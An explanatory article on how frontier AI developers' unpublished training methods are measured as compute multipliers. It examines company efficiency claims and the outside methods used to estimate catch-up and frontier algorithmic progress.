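# Unpublished algorithmic advances at frontier AI companies and the uneven leads they may create

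## What an unpublished advance is and how its size is measured

An unpublished advance is an improvement that an AI developer uses in training its models while outsiders lack the idea, the working details, or the knowledge that it improves results at large scale. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have disclosed less and less about their methods since about 2020. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of policy questions, calls what they withhold "algorithmic secrets" and attributes the secrecy to commercial interest.

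Outsiders use public papers, and models whose training cost is disclosed or can be estimated, to estimate how fast AI methods improve. This leaves open how much progress they have missed and whether the missing part makes their estimates too high or too low. It also leaves open whether secret methods let a single company pull ahead in jumps while the field as a whole appears to advance at a steady pace. Answering these questions requires first deciding what counts as an advance and what unit to measure it in.

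### Compute as the unit

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) follows a common convention for calculating it, which is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1e25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

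With the method held fixed, more compute gives a better model, and the relation is regular enough to draw as a curve. A better method shifts that curve, so the same score takes less compute. If a company needed 3e25 FLOP to reach some score with last year's method and needs 1e25 FLOP with this year's, the new method is a 3x compute multiplier. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses that term in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Research papers more often use "compute-equivalent gain". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) apply this term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to improvements that come after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They asked how much extra training compute would have helped as much.

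Independent gains multiply, so three gains of 1.3x combine to 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2x. Two techniques that fix the same problem are not independent, and won't both give their full gain when combined. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that multiplying separately measured gains can overstate their combined effect.

Algorithmic progress is the accumulation of all such gains. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers better training data. An essay published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses "software progress" instead for this reason.

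Effective compute is training compute times the accumulated multipliers from better methods, measured against a stated baseline. If the company in the example now trains a model with 3e25 FLOP using its 3x method, it has 9e25 FLOP of effective compute relative to last year's method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version the company has since replaced, required a new safety assessment for any model with at least 4x the effective compute of the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, whatever mix of added compute and better algorithms produced the increase.

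From test scores, an outsider may be able to estimate that a model has about 9e25 FLOP of effective compute, but not how much training compute was used or how efficient the method was. A company that used 3e25 FLOP with a 3x method and a company that used 9e25 FLOP with last year's method end up with equally good models, and only someone who knows the training compute can tell which is which.

### A multiplier needs a budget and a baseline

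The curves for the old and new methods may not be parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), where C is the compute the old method uses and C/f(C) is the compute the new method needs to reach the same performance. In the example, f(3e25) = 3, but f could be different at a tenth or ten times that budget. An advance is scale-dependent if f changes with C, and f usually rises as C grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The gain might be 1.1x in a run of 1e20 FLOP and 4x in a run of 1e25 FLOP.

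A company can therefore honestly report two different figures for the same year's work. In another of Davidson's invented cases, a company trains a model on 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and, with improved methods, another on 3e25 FLOP in 2026. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, they would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of a little over 3x. Alternatively, the company could run the 2026 methods on the 1e25 FLOP used in 2025. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5e25 FLOP to match that result, a gain of 2.5x. The larger figure includes what the new methods gained from the larger run. Both calculations require a scaling curve for the previous year's private methods, which outsiders don't have.

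The choice of baseline can distort the measurement even more. Suppose a developer adopts one scale-dependent method and then only increases the size of its training runs. Its multiplier rises every year when measured against the method it gave up, but it has made no algorithmic progress relative to its own practice of the year before. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that a rate of progress can look exponential from one reference point and be zero from another. A rumour that some company's methods are "20x better" therefore means little without the baseline and the compute budget.

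Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, set the baseline by imagining the models of 2012 "scaled up" until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Nobody ran this experiment. The usual substitute is to train a series of smaller models with the old method and extrapolate the curve of their results, which is reliable only while the curve keeps its shape.

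Some valuable knowledge can't sensibly be expressed as a multiplier. Very large training runs fail in ways that small ones don't, because gradients explode, memory runs out or the machines become too slow. Patel and Han suggest that much research on model design mainly helped by raising these limits, so that developers could use more compute. If the old method stops improving at some point, no amount of compute will let it match the new method's results beyond that point, and the multiplier there is undefined. If only one company knew how to keep such a run stable, it would have an important secret that a table of efficiency gains might omit.

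### What exactly is secret

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes American trade-secret law as protecting information that is not generally known, that has economic value for that reason, and that its holder takes reasonable precautions to keep secret. The article adds that companies often claim trade secrecy for information that may not qualify, so the claim alone is weak evidence that the information is valuable. In AI training, the valuable information could be any of three things, and people who argue about "how much is hidden" often mean different ones.

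An unpublished advance could be a secret in the most obvious sense, an idea that nobody outside the company has had, or at least written down, such as a new architecture or training objective.

An unpublished advance could be the knowledge that a published idea works at large scale. Recurrent depth, in which a model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times, was in print the year before Kahn (2026) reported, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, that OpenAI had used it in an unreleased model. Most published ideas of this sort have been tested only on small models. Many look good there and fail at scale, while a scale-dependent advance may look poor on small models and work well on large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that even someone who knew in advance that an idea was scale-dependent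 would have to test it at many sizes to learn its multiplier. Those tests take a lot of compute. A company that has run them knows which published ideas to use and which to ignore, and its competitors can't learn this just by reading the same papers.

The secret could also lie in the details that make a known idea work, such as the proportions of web text, code and other material in the training data, and how the developer filters it. Other details are the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the model makes at each step, and the order of the training stages, for instance when to switch from general text to problems with checkable answers. An outsider who knows the idea but not these details may get a poor result and conclude that the idea is worth little. Gundlach and colleagues recount a similar case from public research. Researchers long believed that one standard training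 procedure, SGD, was inherently worse than another, Adam, for the Transformer models that now dominate the field, but later researchers nearly closed the gap by choosing better settings.

If the three 1.3x gains described earlier belong to one company and come from an idea nobody else knows, a published idea that only the company has proved at scale, and its own data mixture, the size of its unpublished advance depends on which gains count as unpublished. Counting only the unknown idea gives 1.3x. Adding the private proof at scale brings the figure to about 1.7x, and adding the data mixture brings it to 2.2x. The right figure depends on the question. The 1.3x figure is the relevant one for judging whether companies have found principles unknown to public science. It would badly understate how much further the company gets than a competent outsider on a given budget, which is 2.2x.

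Competitors working on the same problems may well find the same solution and each keep it secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* mentions an old complaint against trade secrecy, that it leads companies to duplicate one another's projects. An advance that every frontier developer has and none has published counts in full toward the hidden total, but it gives none of them a lead over the others.

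### Hidden methods and hidden models

A hidden model is a finished system that its developer has not released. Amodei mentions that companies use some of their chips to train larger models "that are not yet ready", so such systems routinely exist. They are not necessarily evidence of unpublished methods, because an unreleased model's strength may come from a larger budget and published techniques. A released model may also rely on unpublished methods, since outsiders can test what it can do without learning how the company trained it.

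Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, makes the two harder to tell apart. Suppose a company uses 1e26 FLOP to train a large model, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a small model on 1e25 FLOP. The small model does as well as models that used to need 3e25. Outsiders who count only the small model's compute, which Epoch AI describes as the usual practice, will conclude that the company has a method that needs a third of the compute, although the gain may have come largely from the unreleased large model. This 3x gain would not carry over to the company's next large model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but a developer whose largest run so far was 1e25 FLOP cannot use it to reach higher capabilities on the same 1e25. Epoch AI notes that the definition of effective compute partly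 breaks down here for that reason.

### Progress at the frontier and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is how quickly better methods raise the highest capability, given some growth in compute. Catch-up progress is much easier to measure because it requires only a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what the best developers would have achieved with this year's compute and last year's methods, which nobody observes.

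Catch-up and frontier progress can move at different speeds. Followers catch up faster because they know the thing can be done, may have heard something of how, and can distil from models that already do it. But if extra compute yields less and less at the frontier, better methods matter more there. Catch-up figures can also miss an unpublished advance that helped a frontier developer reach a capability first. Hernandez and Brown observed that the first system to reach a capability may rest on breakthroughs that saved an enormous amount of compute, perhaps a thousandfold, and that a series beginning with that first success leaves this saving out.

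### Lumpy progress

According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and occasionally finds one of about 10x. Because gains multiply, it takes between twelve and thirteen of the small ones to equal one 10x gain. A developer that found twelve small ones and one 10x gain would get about half of its progress, on a logarithmic scale, from the 10x gain. Progress is lumpy when a few large steps make up most of the total.

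Progress can be uneven at each developer and still be smooth across the field. Suppose five developers start out equal, and over five years each makes one 10x discovery, keeps it secret and makes no other progress. If each discovery comes in a different year, the developers' average efficiency rises by about 1.6x every year (using the geometric average, which suits quantities that multiply). An observer who plots only that average sees a steady trend and might predict next year's value quite well. But each developer improves tenfold in one year and not at all in the other four, and after the first year one developer is 10x ahead of the rest. Combining results hides jumps in other settings too. Hernandez and Brown partly attribute an unusually smooth trend in optimisation software to a measure that combined many problems of varying difficulty.

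If the first discoverer instead publishes at once and all five adopt the method in the same year, the field's average rises by 10x and nobody gains a lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the general point that when a trick helps every company equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Evidence of sudden jumps in the field's progress is therefore not evidence of sudden jumps in the distance between developers, or vice versa.

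Scale-dependent advances also make even a single developer's progress harder to interpret. If a method's multiplier grows with compute, the developer benefits gradually, over several generations of larger models. The developer's scores may then rise fairly steadily for years because of one idea.

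## What companies withhold and what they say about their own gains

The present secrecy dates to about March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, compute, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Three years earlier, it had disclosed the number of parameters, the mixture of training data and the compute in its GPT-3 paper.

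The GPT-4 report did contain one result about training. Shortly after the run began, OpenAI predicted the finished model's loss (its average error at predicting text) by extrapolating from smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company that can do this has a reliable scaling curve for its own methods, which it needs to measure its algorithmic progress.

### What developers have stopped publishing

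Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had toughened its internal review of research papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Unlike the embargo, which only delays disclosure, the review can stop a paper permanently, and outsiders have no list of the papers it stopped.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of that drop may be due to the new questions and newly scored companies in the 2025 edition. Many of the questions, such as those about how people use a model after release, are unrelated to training efficiency. But companies disclosed least about a group of subjects that included training data and training compute, the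 two things an outsider most needs to estimate a compute multiplier.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, using Epoch AI's database. Developers released 80 of them without training code and only 4 with code under an open-source licence. In 2020, the numbers with and without open code were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld parameter counts, training dataset sizes and training durations for several of the most resource-intensive models. Epoch AI selects notable models by hand, so these figures describe well-known models, not everything that companies build.

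But the amount of unreleased code is a poor measure of how many ideas companies withhold. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the methods behind its V3 model in a paper, and a competent team can learn a lot from it without the original code. The figure of 80 out of 95 therefore overstates how many developers kept their ideas to themselves. Even a complete code release, however, would leave out most of what a company learns from failed experiments, such as which published ideas stop working in large runs.

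Withholding also makes its own effect harder for outsiders to measure. When a developer doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI tries to estimate it from the hardware or from the model's size and data. According to Stanford HAI, if neither is possible, Epoch may infer the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. A secret method that makes training three times as efficient would then look like three times the compute, so anyone using the estimate to look for an efficiency gain wouldn't find one.

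These records don't show how large the unpublished advances are. A company with a secret 10x method and a company with a secret 1.1x method can omit the same details from their reports. Secrecy has few downsides for a company, so it may withhold even a small advance because publishing would help a competitor slightly. It may also have reasons unrelated to efficiency. A list of training data can lead to copyright claims, and a disclosed training budget can show that a disappointing model was expensive. The records do establish that companies believe disclosure would hurt them, and that they have acted on this belief more often since 2023.

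### Amodei's 4x a year and OpenAI's tenfold gain

Company statements come from people who have seen the private scaling curves. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the curve was shifting by about 4x a year. He compared this with the 1.68x a year that his team at OpenAI had published in 2020, which he said left out "efficiency and hardware".

His 4x seems to include gains from better chips, because he counts new generations of chips among the things that shift the curve and gives his examples in dollars. A saving in dollars can come from cheaper computation as well as from using fewer FLOP. If chips delivered 1.4x as much computation per dollar each year, for instance, a 4x fall in cost would need only a 2.9x improvement in methods.

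To keep up with progress of 4x a year, a company would need seven or eight of the 1.2x gains Amodei describes every year, or two of the 2x gains. One 10x gain would equal about 20 months of ordinary progress. But Amodei says only that the 10x gains come "every once in a while". If a company finds one every five years, these gains supply a third of its total progress on a logarithmic scale, and if it finds one every two years, they supply more than four fifths. His essay is thus compatible with either fairly smooth or very uneven progress at each company.

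If Google DeepMind's methods improved at the same rate of 4x a year and the six-month embargo were its only restriction, its published methods would be roughly 2x behind its private ones.

Amodei used the 4x figure to argue that DeepSeek's V3 model was no surprise. DeepSeek said the model cost about $6 million to train, and many commentators took this as a sign that American companies had wasted enormous sums. Amodei reasoned that a year of normal progress should make a model three or four times cheaper than the American models of the year before. He judged V3 to be about 2x behind those models on the scaling curve, so he considered a cost about 8x lower "totally normal". He said his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

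Eight times $6 million is $48 million, so the figures are consistent, but they are hard to check further because Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. If Sonnet cost $20 million, DeepSeek spent 3.3x less and was well short of the trend; if it cost $60 million, DeepSeek spent 10x less and was slightly ahead. Amodei, who knows the cost, wrote that DeepSeek was on trend "at best". But he also runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would have been harder to justify if DeepSeek had found a way to do without the chips.

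A month later, OpenAI (2025) mentioned briefly in the GPT-4.5 system card that the model improves on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". The two releases were a little under two years apart, so a gain of exactly 10x would be about 3.2x a year. Amodei's 4x a year would give a gain of about 15x, which is also "more than 10x". The two companies' statements are therefore consistent, but they would also be consistent if the true rates were quite different.

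"Computational efficiency" here most naturally means that GPT-4's methods would have needed over ten times the compute to match GPT-4.5. It could also mean that OpenAI used its chips more efficiently, or that GPT-4.5 needs less computation per answer than a version of GPT-4 with equal ability would. The card mentions "new supervision techniques" and training data derived from smaller models, but doesn't connect either to the tenfold gain.

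OpenAI also admitted, in the same sentence as the figure, that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article about the release, points out that the updated card no longer contained those words. OpenAI had reason to be careful, since its largest model had scored below its smaller reasoning models on most of the tests in the card. Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which they practise on problems and are rewarded for good answers. GPT-4.5 lacked that stage, and a 10x gain in the efficiency of ordinary training did not make up for it.

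### How a company would calculate such a figure

Neither Amodei nor OpenAI explained how they arrived at their numbers. Davidson thinks the natural method is to compare the full-size new model with last year's scaling curve. In his invented example, this gives a gain of a little over 3x, while running the new methods on last year's budget gives 2.5x.

The larger figure depends on a longer extrapolation. The company's biggest run with its 2025 methods used 1e25 FLOP, and those methods would have needed 1e26 to match the new model, so the company has to extend their curve tenfold. The calculation at fixed compute extends the curve only to 2.5e25. If the old methods would have performed worse than the curve predicts above 1e25, because of unstable training or a shortage of good data, the company will underestimate how much it gained.

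The larger figure is the right one for estimating how far behind a company would be today if it had kept last year's methods. Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could set off very rapid progress while the supply of chips stays nearly constant. For that question, the gain at fixed compute is the right measure, and the larger figure is too high.

He expects the difference to be small in practice, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months. His invented figures for mixture of experts, 1.1x at 1e20 FLOP and 4x at 1e25, illustrate why. If the multiplier grows smoothly between those points, it rises by only about 13% each time compute triples. A company that adopts the method this year, in a run three times the size of last year's, will therefore overstate the gain at fixed compute by about that much. Someone who compares a 1e25 run with much earlier runs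 at 1e20 will credit the method with the full 4x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that published estimates might have this second problem, with much of the measured gain coming from scaling up a handful of such methods.

Davidson also mentions hearing rumours of "10x/year efficiency gains" at AI companies, and guesses that they come from the natural procedure. He doesn't name a company or model. If the rumours were true and the proportions matched those in his example, the gain at fixed compute would be 7.5x, still nearly twice Amodei's rate. The baseline is also unknown, so the tenfold gain could equally be over a company's own methods after a bad year or over the best methods in the world.

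### Meta's weak baseline

Meta had a disappointing 2025 with its Llama 4 models and rebuilt its training methods over nine months. Its *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that the new methods match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta is more open than OpenAI about how it got the number. It trained a series of small models with the new methods, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

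Meta is much less open about its methods than about its efficiency gains. *Life After Llama*, a news article on the release, says Meta has not disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. The Llama models had been open-weight, so Meta began to boast about its efficiency at about the time it stopped letting outsiders examine its best model.

Meta's reported tenfold efficiency gain is relative to Llama 4 Maverick, so its significance depends on how efficient Maverick's methods were. Magic, an American start-up that trains models for programming, compared several companies' results in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It interpreted Meta's announcement as showing that Muse Spark's methods are 3.3x as efficient as those behind Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the two comparisons measure roughly the same thing,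 Kimi K2's methods were already about 3x as efficient as Maverick's. In that case, almost half of Meta's gain, on a logarithmic scale, only brought it level with a model that anyone could download.

Magic also estimates a 2.5x gain for Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, over Kimi K2. Moonshot described Kimi K3 in a paper, while Meta disclosed almost nothing about Muse Spark, yet these figures make Meta's methods only about 1.3x better than those behind Kimi K3. Each company ran its own tests, so a difference that small may not be real. Someone who read only Meta's announcement could easily have concluded that Meta was withholding a 10x improvement.

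Meta's figure is also weak because it comes from small models, and the gain may differ in a large run. Magic reports that many changes that improved its tiny models did not improve big ones.

### Magic's fiftyfold claim

Magic's claim for its own methods is both the boldest and the best documented. The company says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, with about 50x less compute, for around half a million dollars. (A base model has been through pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, but not the later stages.) It then trained a model with ten times as much compute that did better than every open base model the company tested.

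Magic measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen in training. The scores are in bits per byte, the average amount of information the model still lacks about each byte of text (roughly one character), and lower is better. Magic trained models at about 1e21, 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP, drew a curve through their scores and found the compute at which the curve matched each competitor's score. The multiplier is the competitor's compute divided by that amount. The results on five of Magic's tests were as follows.

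| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29x | 48x | 31x | 47x |
| Research papers, all subjects | 24x | 45x | 41x | 35x |
| Computer science papers | 62x | 120x | 108x | 69x |
| Mathematics papers | 12x | 21x | 16x | 22x |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 72x | 127x | 58x | 15x |

The compute multiplier against DeepSeek V4 Pro alone ranges from 21x to 127x, depending on the text, partly because the curves are very flat at this level. On private code, Magic's score improved only from 0.202 to 0.194 when it increased compute tenfold in its largest run. At that slope, a measurement error or test advantage of just 0.001 in a competitor's score would change the multiplier by about a third.

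A developer that trains mostly on the kind of material it later tests will get a high multiplier on those tests, and some of that gain comes from specialising. Magic wants to build a model for programming and AI research, and it deliberately gives less weight to local news, sport and facts about well-known people, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot train models for general use. Kimi K3 also wrote Magic's solutions to maths problems, so these solutions favour any developer whose training data contains a lot of text in the style of recent AI models.

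Magic tested on its own private code and on code bought from other start-ups, removed documents that overlapped with its training data, and had another company, Fireworks, confirm the competitors' scores. These precautions make it unlikely that the result is a simple mistake or that the model had memorised the answers, but they don't remove the advantage of specialising. A start-up with few chips also has an obvious interest in persuading investors that methods can take the place of chips.

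If the figures are right, even if only for code, Magic's methods are about 31x as efficient as Kimi K2's, against 3.3x for Meta's. That would put a small start-up about nine times ahead of one of the richest companies in the field. Much of the difference seems likely to come from Magic's focus on code and from differences between the tests, though Magic may also have found things that Meta missed. Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, whose gains multiplied together, so even by its own account there was no single big secret for a competitor to steal.

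### How much of a stated gain is data

Meta and Magic both count better data in the total gains they report, and public experiments suggest that data could account for the larger part. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. If Meta's tenfold gain divided in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, about 4.5x would come from data and 2.2x from everything else. Patel and Han worked with at most 1e19 FLOP, about a millionth of a 1e25 FLOP run, so the proportion may be quite different at the frontier.

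How much of a gain comes from better algorithms and how much from better data affects what a competitor could copy. An engineer who moves to another company can remember a new architecture, and she may also remember how her team filtered its data. Her new employer would still have to collect and filter the text again to reproduce a cleaned dataset of several trillion tokens. A company that announces a single 10x figure doesn't reveal how much of its advantage departing staff could take with them.

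Data can also make a gain look more general than it is. Better architecture usually helps a model with all kinds of text, whereas a new collection of maths problems may help mainly with maths. If a company adds such a collection and then measures its progress with maths tests, it will find a large multiplier that would be smaller on tests of history or law. This could explain the spread in Magic's results, but so could random differences between tests.

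### OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more, for opposite reasons

In November 2026 OpenAI published more about its training results than it had for years, releasing the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, found that the decline in loss sped up abruptly in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

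A break like this could come from an important unpublished advance, but it could also come from much larger training runs. Without knowing each model's compute, outsiders can't convert the fall in loss into a compute multiplier. Because the test text is limited to OpenAI's codebase, the break could also come from newer models training on far more professional code than older ones did. Their loss would then fall faster on the codebase than on, say, novels.

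According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimated that the decline in loss had accelerated by a factor of four to ten, but found no equivalent acceleration in measures of capability. Researchers disagree about why. A given fall in loss may improve ability less than it used to, or loss on one company's code may have become a poor guide to general ability.

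Anthropic replied on December 4, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set benchmark records, had used less than 1e26 FLOP. He credited rapid algorithmic progress. Radar Digital also reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, even though each was more capable than the last on Anthropic's internal index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, so someone who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed it, along with any secret advance in that stage of training.

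Kaplan's statement sets an upper limit on compute but gives no baseline from which to calculate a multiplier. "Most" also allows for exceptions, which could include the strongest models. The compute spent on one model also excludes the compute spent on any larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Amodei had denied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with the help of a larger model, but his denial covered only that 2024 model.

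Both companies were arguing about regulation when they released these numbers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed on November 22 that developers use pretraining measurements to set shared limits on the most advanced AI. Kaplan objected that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, with risks of its own. OpenAI's figures make pretraining loss look important, while Anthropic's make it look like an incomplete measure. The numbers may all be correct, but each company chose which private records to release, and outsiders can't tell what the rest contain.

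Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure measures how much work staff get done with AI help, though people could easily mistake it for a gain in training efficiency. Staff who get more done may find compute multipliers sooner, but a company could write ten times as much code and still need the same number of FLOP to train a given model.

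Companies could make their efficiency claims much easier to check without revealing their methods. Davidson asks them to publish the measurements behind his two calculations. A competitor would learn from them roughly how well something had worked, but would still have to find out what it was.

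## How outsiders estimate efficiency gains from released models

Outsiders can't see a developer's scaling curves, so they estimate efficiency gains from its models' release dates, test scores and estimated training compute. They attribute any improvement that the added compute doesn't explain to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Any error in the other estimates therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress. If an outsider thinks a model used 1e25 FLOP when it really used 3e25, they will mistake the threefold difference in compute for better methods.

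Outsiders use two kinds of method, which Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". The first holds a capability fixed and tracks the compute needed to reach it. The second fits an equation to all the models at once.

### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

The researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots the remaining models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The points form a falling line, and its slope gives the annual rate of catch-up progress.

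Scher checked the method on two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6e24 FLOP, including a small allowance for later training stages. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about 7.8e23 FLOP, an 11x reduction that is equivalent to more than 45x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so part of the saving in training compute depends on longer answers.

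In December 2025 Scher applied the method to about 80 models released since March 2023. The capability scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures came from Epoch AI's database. Scher kept only the figures that Epoch rated "Confident" or "Likely". For many open-weight models, anyone can calculate the compute from the size and data the developer disclosed. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. Scher excluded models without a good estimate, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1.

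Scher drew separate lines at five-point intervals on the index. The compute needed fell by 8.6x a year at 20 points, 210x at 25 points and nearly 30,000x at 45 points. The median was 16x. The average on a logarithmic scale, using Scher's own weights, was 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x. The 45-point line covers only seven months and six record-holders, but leaving it out would cut the weighted average to about 25x.

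The individual lines also depend heavily on which compute figures a researcher accepts. GPT-4 is the starting point at the four lowest thresholds. When Scher used only the "Confident" figures, which exclude GPT-4, the rate at the 10-point threshold fell from 70x to 1.2x, while the rate at the 20-point threshold rose from 8.6x to 40x. The median barely changed, to 13x, so it is a better summary than any single line.

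One critic objected that the result came mainly from two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both were widely thought to have reached their scores through sheer compute, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. How quickly others catch up with Grok would then be a poor guide to how quickly they catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher reran the analysis without both models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic withdrew the claim that they were the main cause, but pointed out that removing just two models had still changed the average a lot.

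Scher conceded that OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, and that including it would have made that line less steep. The critic also thought developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make catch-up look faster than it is.

Scher and the critic disagreed less about the forecast than about the method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP. Scher expected that a year later some model would reach 65 with 20x less compute, while the critic expected about 13x less. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress was also 20x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

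### Adding time to a scaling law

A single capability level uses only a handful of models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, instead used models of all levels, by adding calendar time to an existing scaling law:

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^a + B / (D × q_D)^b

L is the model's loss on a test text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two losses are, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

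The time terms are q_N and q_D. Both equal 1 in a chosen base year, Y0, and then grow exponentially:

q_N = exp(g_N × (Y − Y0)) and q_D = exp(g_D × (Y − Y0))

Here Y is the publication date and g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. If q_D is 2, a model learns as much from one trillion tokens as a base-year model would from two trillion. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate g_N + g_D.

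To estimate these rates, Ho and colleagues collected results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. This gave them 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, with scores on standard texts from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences. They needed to know each model's size and amount of training data, which excluded developers that kept these secret. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by withholding one model at a time and predicting its result. In their preferred version, E is zero because the data weren't sufficient to determine its value.

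According to this version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% range: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (range: 1.8x to 6.4x), which people usually quote as 3x. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5x and 64x.

The combined rate is more certain than its parts. The published coefficients imply that q_N grew by about 6% a year and q_D by about 2.5x, so almost all the progress would have come from using data better. But when the researchers resampled the models, one rate tended to rise as the other fell, and only the total stayed clearly positive. Finding better text and learning more from the same text would also look the same in the equation.

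Developers made their models larger while improving their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If the fit underestimates the effect of compute, it attributes too much of the improvement to the time terms. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on a given date, which can bias the estimated rate of progress, and that a year's progress improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale.

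Ho and colleagues also tried the fixed-score method on their data. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another early language model, halved every 14.9 months. These rates equal efficiency gains of 4.1x and 1.7x per year. The researchers preferred the equation partly because its result doesn't depend on choosing one model to match.

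The study is now best treated as a historical record, because more than half of its models were not Transformers and its data ends in the year OpenAI stopped disclosing the size of its main models. It is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, cites a 2024 study for its figure on algorithmic efficiency.

### Replacing loss with a capability scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but models soon reach the top of each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Researchers can work out the relative difficulty of two benchmarks if some models have taken both, even when the oldest and newest models never took the same test. Epoch AI uses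 the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

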